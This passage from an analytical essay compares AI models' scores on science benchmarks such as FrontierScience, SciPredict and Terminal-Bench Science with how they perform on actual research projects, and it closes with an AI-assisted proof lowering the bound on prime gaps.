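Some research problems also test recall. One asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its properties, and how chemists can make the change. An answer earns one of the 10 points only if it describes a particular reaction with sulfur compounds called thiolates and explains why potassium or caesium ions affect it differently from sodium ions. The question mentions neither thiolates nor these ions. A model that proposed another workable method would lose the point, although finding another method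 is a normal part of research.

Newer systems score much higher. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists 38.3% on the research set for Meta's Muse Spark. The model card *Apodex 1.0 mini* reports 87.4% on the olympiad set and 46.7% on the research set for Apodex-1.0-H. *Apodex 1.1 mini* reports that a team of cooperating agents scored 63.3% on the research set, which would be 38 of the 60 problems. The Apodex systems could search the web, except for sites that host the benchmark, so the rise reflects tools and teamwork as well as better models.

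Both sets consist of problems that someone has already chosen, stated clearly and solved. OpenAI acknowledges in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) that the benchmark doesn't test whether models can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

### Questions and projects from the same field

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison. Scientists picked eight research projects and identified smaller tasks that such projects involve, like predicting the product of a reaction. They collected 1,125 questions covering 43 of these tasks. Four models also worked on the projects themselves. In a project, the model proposes candidates, such as molecules, and a computer program scores them. The model then receives the scores and proposes new ones.

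GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but 60% to 75% on the new questions, depending on the field. This gap is weak evidence about research ability, because experts can't answer some of the questions without software either. The projects are more informative, especially two that gave very different results from the related questions.

The first involves metal complexes, which consist of a metal atom with other molecules, called ligands, attached to it. Ten questions covered their properties. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, four of these questions got no correct answer from any of four leading models, and no question got a correct answer from all four. Its breakdown adds up to 10 correct answers out of 40.

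In the project, the models searched 1.37 million possible palladium complexes, built from 50 ligands, for the one with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts its electrons. Each run started with 20 random complexes and their properties, and the model proposed 10 more per round. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best complex in all five runs, within about 100 proposals. A random choice of 100 complexes would include it about once in 13,700 tries.

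Song and colleagues suggest that knowing a complex's exact properties matters less than having a sense of which direction to search in. That is plausible, but there are two simpler reasons for the mismatch. First, the questions covered other properties, such as the metal's oxidation state, and gave the models no feedback. Second, the search may be easier than it sounds, because if each ligand adds a roughly fixed amount to the polarisability, the model only has to work out which few of the 50 add the most. The search wasn't trivial, though, since a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning failed in all five runs.

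The second project showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 scored 85% on 48 questions about retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to chemicals a laboratory can buy. In one sample question, the model has to identify a poor choice among four possible steps. In the project, the models had to plan complete routes to 100 difficult molecules, with up to 100 queries for each.

| Method | Molecules solved, of 100 |
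|---|---|
| Best conventional search program | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 |
| Weakest conventional search program | 26 |

Errors add up over a long synthesis route. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a four-step route completely right only 52% of the time. Only 29% of the steps GPT-5 proposed were valid, though it could try again. In 59% of its proposed steps, it used a reaction that wasn't in the project's database, and it often wrote a molecule's structure incorrectly.

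The database comes from US patents, so it may lack some reactions that work. But nobody made the molecules, and a route that counts as solved could still fail in a laboratory. Each model had only one run, so GPT-4o's lead of seven molecules over GPT-5 could be chance, but the 30-molecule gap between GPT-5 and the best search program is too large to be chance.

These two projects were exceptions. In several others, such as finding equations that fit data, the models did well on both the questions and the project, and in one physics project they did badly on both. Four models and eight projects are too small a sample to establish how strongly question scores and project performance are related in general.

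### Predicting the result of an experiment

Researchers usually have some idea of what an experiment will show before they run it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do too. Its 405 questions are based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, so that the models were unlikely to have read the results. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the outcome.

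The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of the test. If each has one correct option, a model that guessed on these and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, only slightly below the weakest model's 14%.

The larger difference between models and experts was in how well their ratings showed which predictions to trust. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they considered most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever feasibility rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no better at showing which predictions were right.

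Suppose a laboratory has 100 planned experiments and wants to skip the 20 with the most predictable results. An expert who is 80% accurate on those 20 would predict 16 correctly, while a model that is 20% accurate would predict 4, although the two might have the same overall test score.

Missing facts don't seem to be the main problem. When experts supplied relevant background knowledge in SciPredict, the models gained only about 3 points on average, far less than Qwen gained on GPQA from the facts supplied in KRUX. When the SciPredict models wrote their own background notes first, most did worse.

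Published experiments may be harder to predict than routine ones because researchers and journals prefer surprising results. SciPredict could therefore underestimate how well models and experts would predict the results of routine laboratory work.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models about future scientific advances. GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79.2% of the time, but when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

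GPT-5.4 did almost equally badly (about 50.3%) on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. More than half of the yes-or-no questions have the answer "no", and many of those are altered versions of real findings. The questions may be hard to judge even with hindsight, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting in particular.

### Computer work in science

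Much scientific work is done on a computer, and the newest models differ far more in how well they do this work than in their exam scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares several models on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench Science, in which agents carry out scientific computing tasks at a command line.

| Model, score in % | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 64.6 |
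| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 22.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 30.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 21.4 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 have the same GPQA score, but Fable 5.1 completed far more of the computing tasks. These models all score too close to the top of GPQA for the benchmark to predict much. A wider range of models would probably show a clearer relationship, since an old model such as GPT-4 would almost certainly do badly on both tests.

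Agents can already improve real scientific software. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to beat existing machine-learning methods on 20 scientific benchmarks. Their average improvements ranged from 4.4% to 10.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, but three benchmarks accounted for more than half of its gain, and it improved results on the other 17 by about 5% on average. This is useful work, though people chose the problems and a program could score every attempt.

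A high average score on longer tasks also doesn't mean that a system can complete them. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests whether agents can complete whole scientific workflows. The best pass rate in quantum chemistry was 60%. In another field, the average score reached 94.9, but no system passed a single task. This can happen if every system gets nearly everything right but fails the same essential requirement. A researcher who needed the finished result would still have to find and fix the error.

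### A new bound on prime gaps

In 2023, GPT-4 got most of AGIEval's fill-in mathematics questions wrong. Three years later, language models were helping to prove new theorems, including one about the gaps between prime numbers. These gaps become larger on average as the numbers grow, but mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are within a fixed distance of each other. For more than a decade, the smallest proven distance was 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. OpenAI published that proof and a second one, which improves part of a bound on unusually large gaps. That part had not changed for more than 80 years.

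GPT-4's low scores therefore reflected what models could do in 2023, not a limit on language models in general. The scores of 25% on FrontierScience's research set and 14% to 26% on SciPredict don't establish such a limit either.

Mathematics has an advantage that many sciences lack, which is that anyone with enough expertise can check a proof without running an experiment. If the proof is in a suitable formal language, a computer can check it too. This makes failed attempts cheap. If a model has a probability p of finding a proof in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

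1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and the checker can discard the failures. A model that scores 1% on a test allowing one answer per question could therefore still be very useful.

A biologist with 300 predictions about how cells will respond to a drug can check most of them only by running the experiments. If 20% of the predictions are right and the model's confidence doesn't help identify them, the biologist will need about five experiments to find each correct one. A simulation can speed up the checking, as it did for the metal complexes, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the real substance.

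Automatic checking doesn't guarantee success. The retrosynthesis project also had it, and the models still lost to the best conventional program. The prime-gap result doesn't show that models can choose a good research problem, because mathematicians had already identified this one as important. Progress on it is also unusually easy to measure, since a smaller number is always better. A biologist choosing between two possible causes of a disease, by contrast, may need years of experiments to learn whether either was worth studying.
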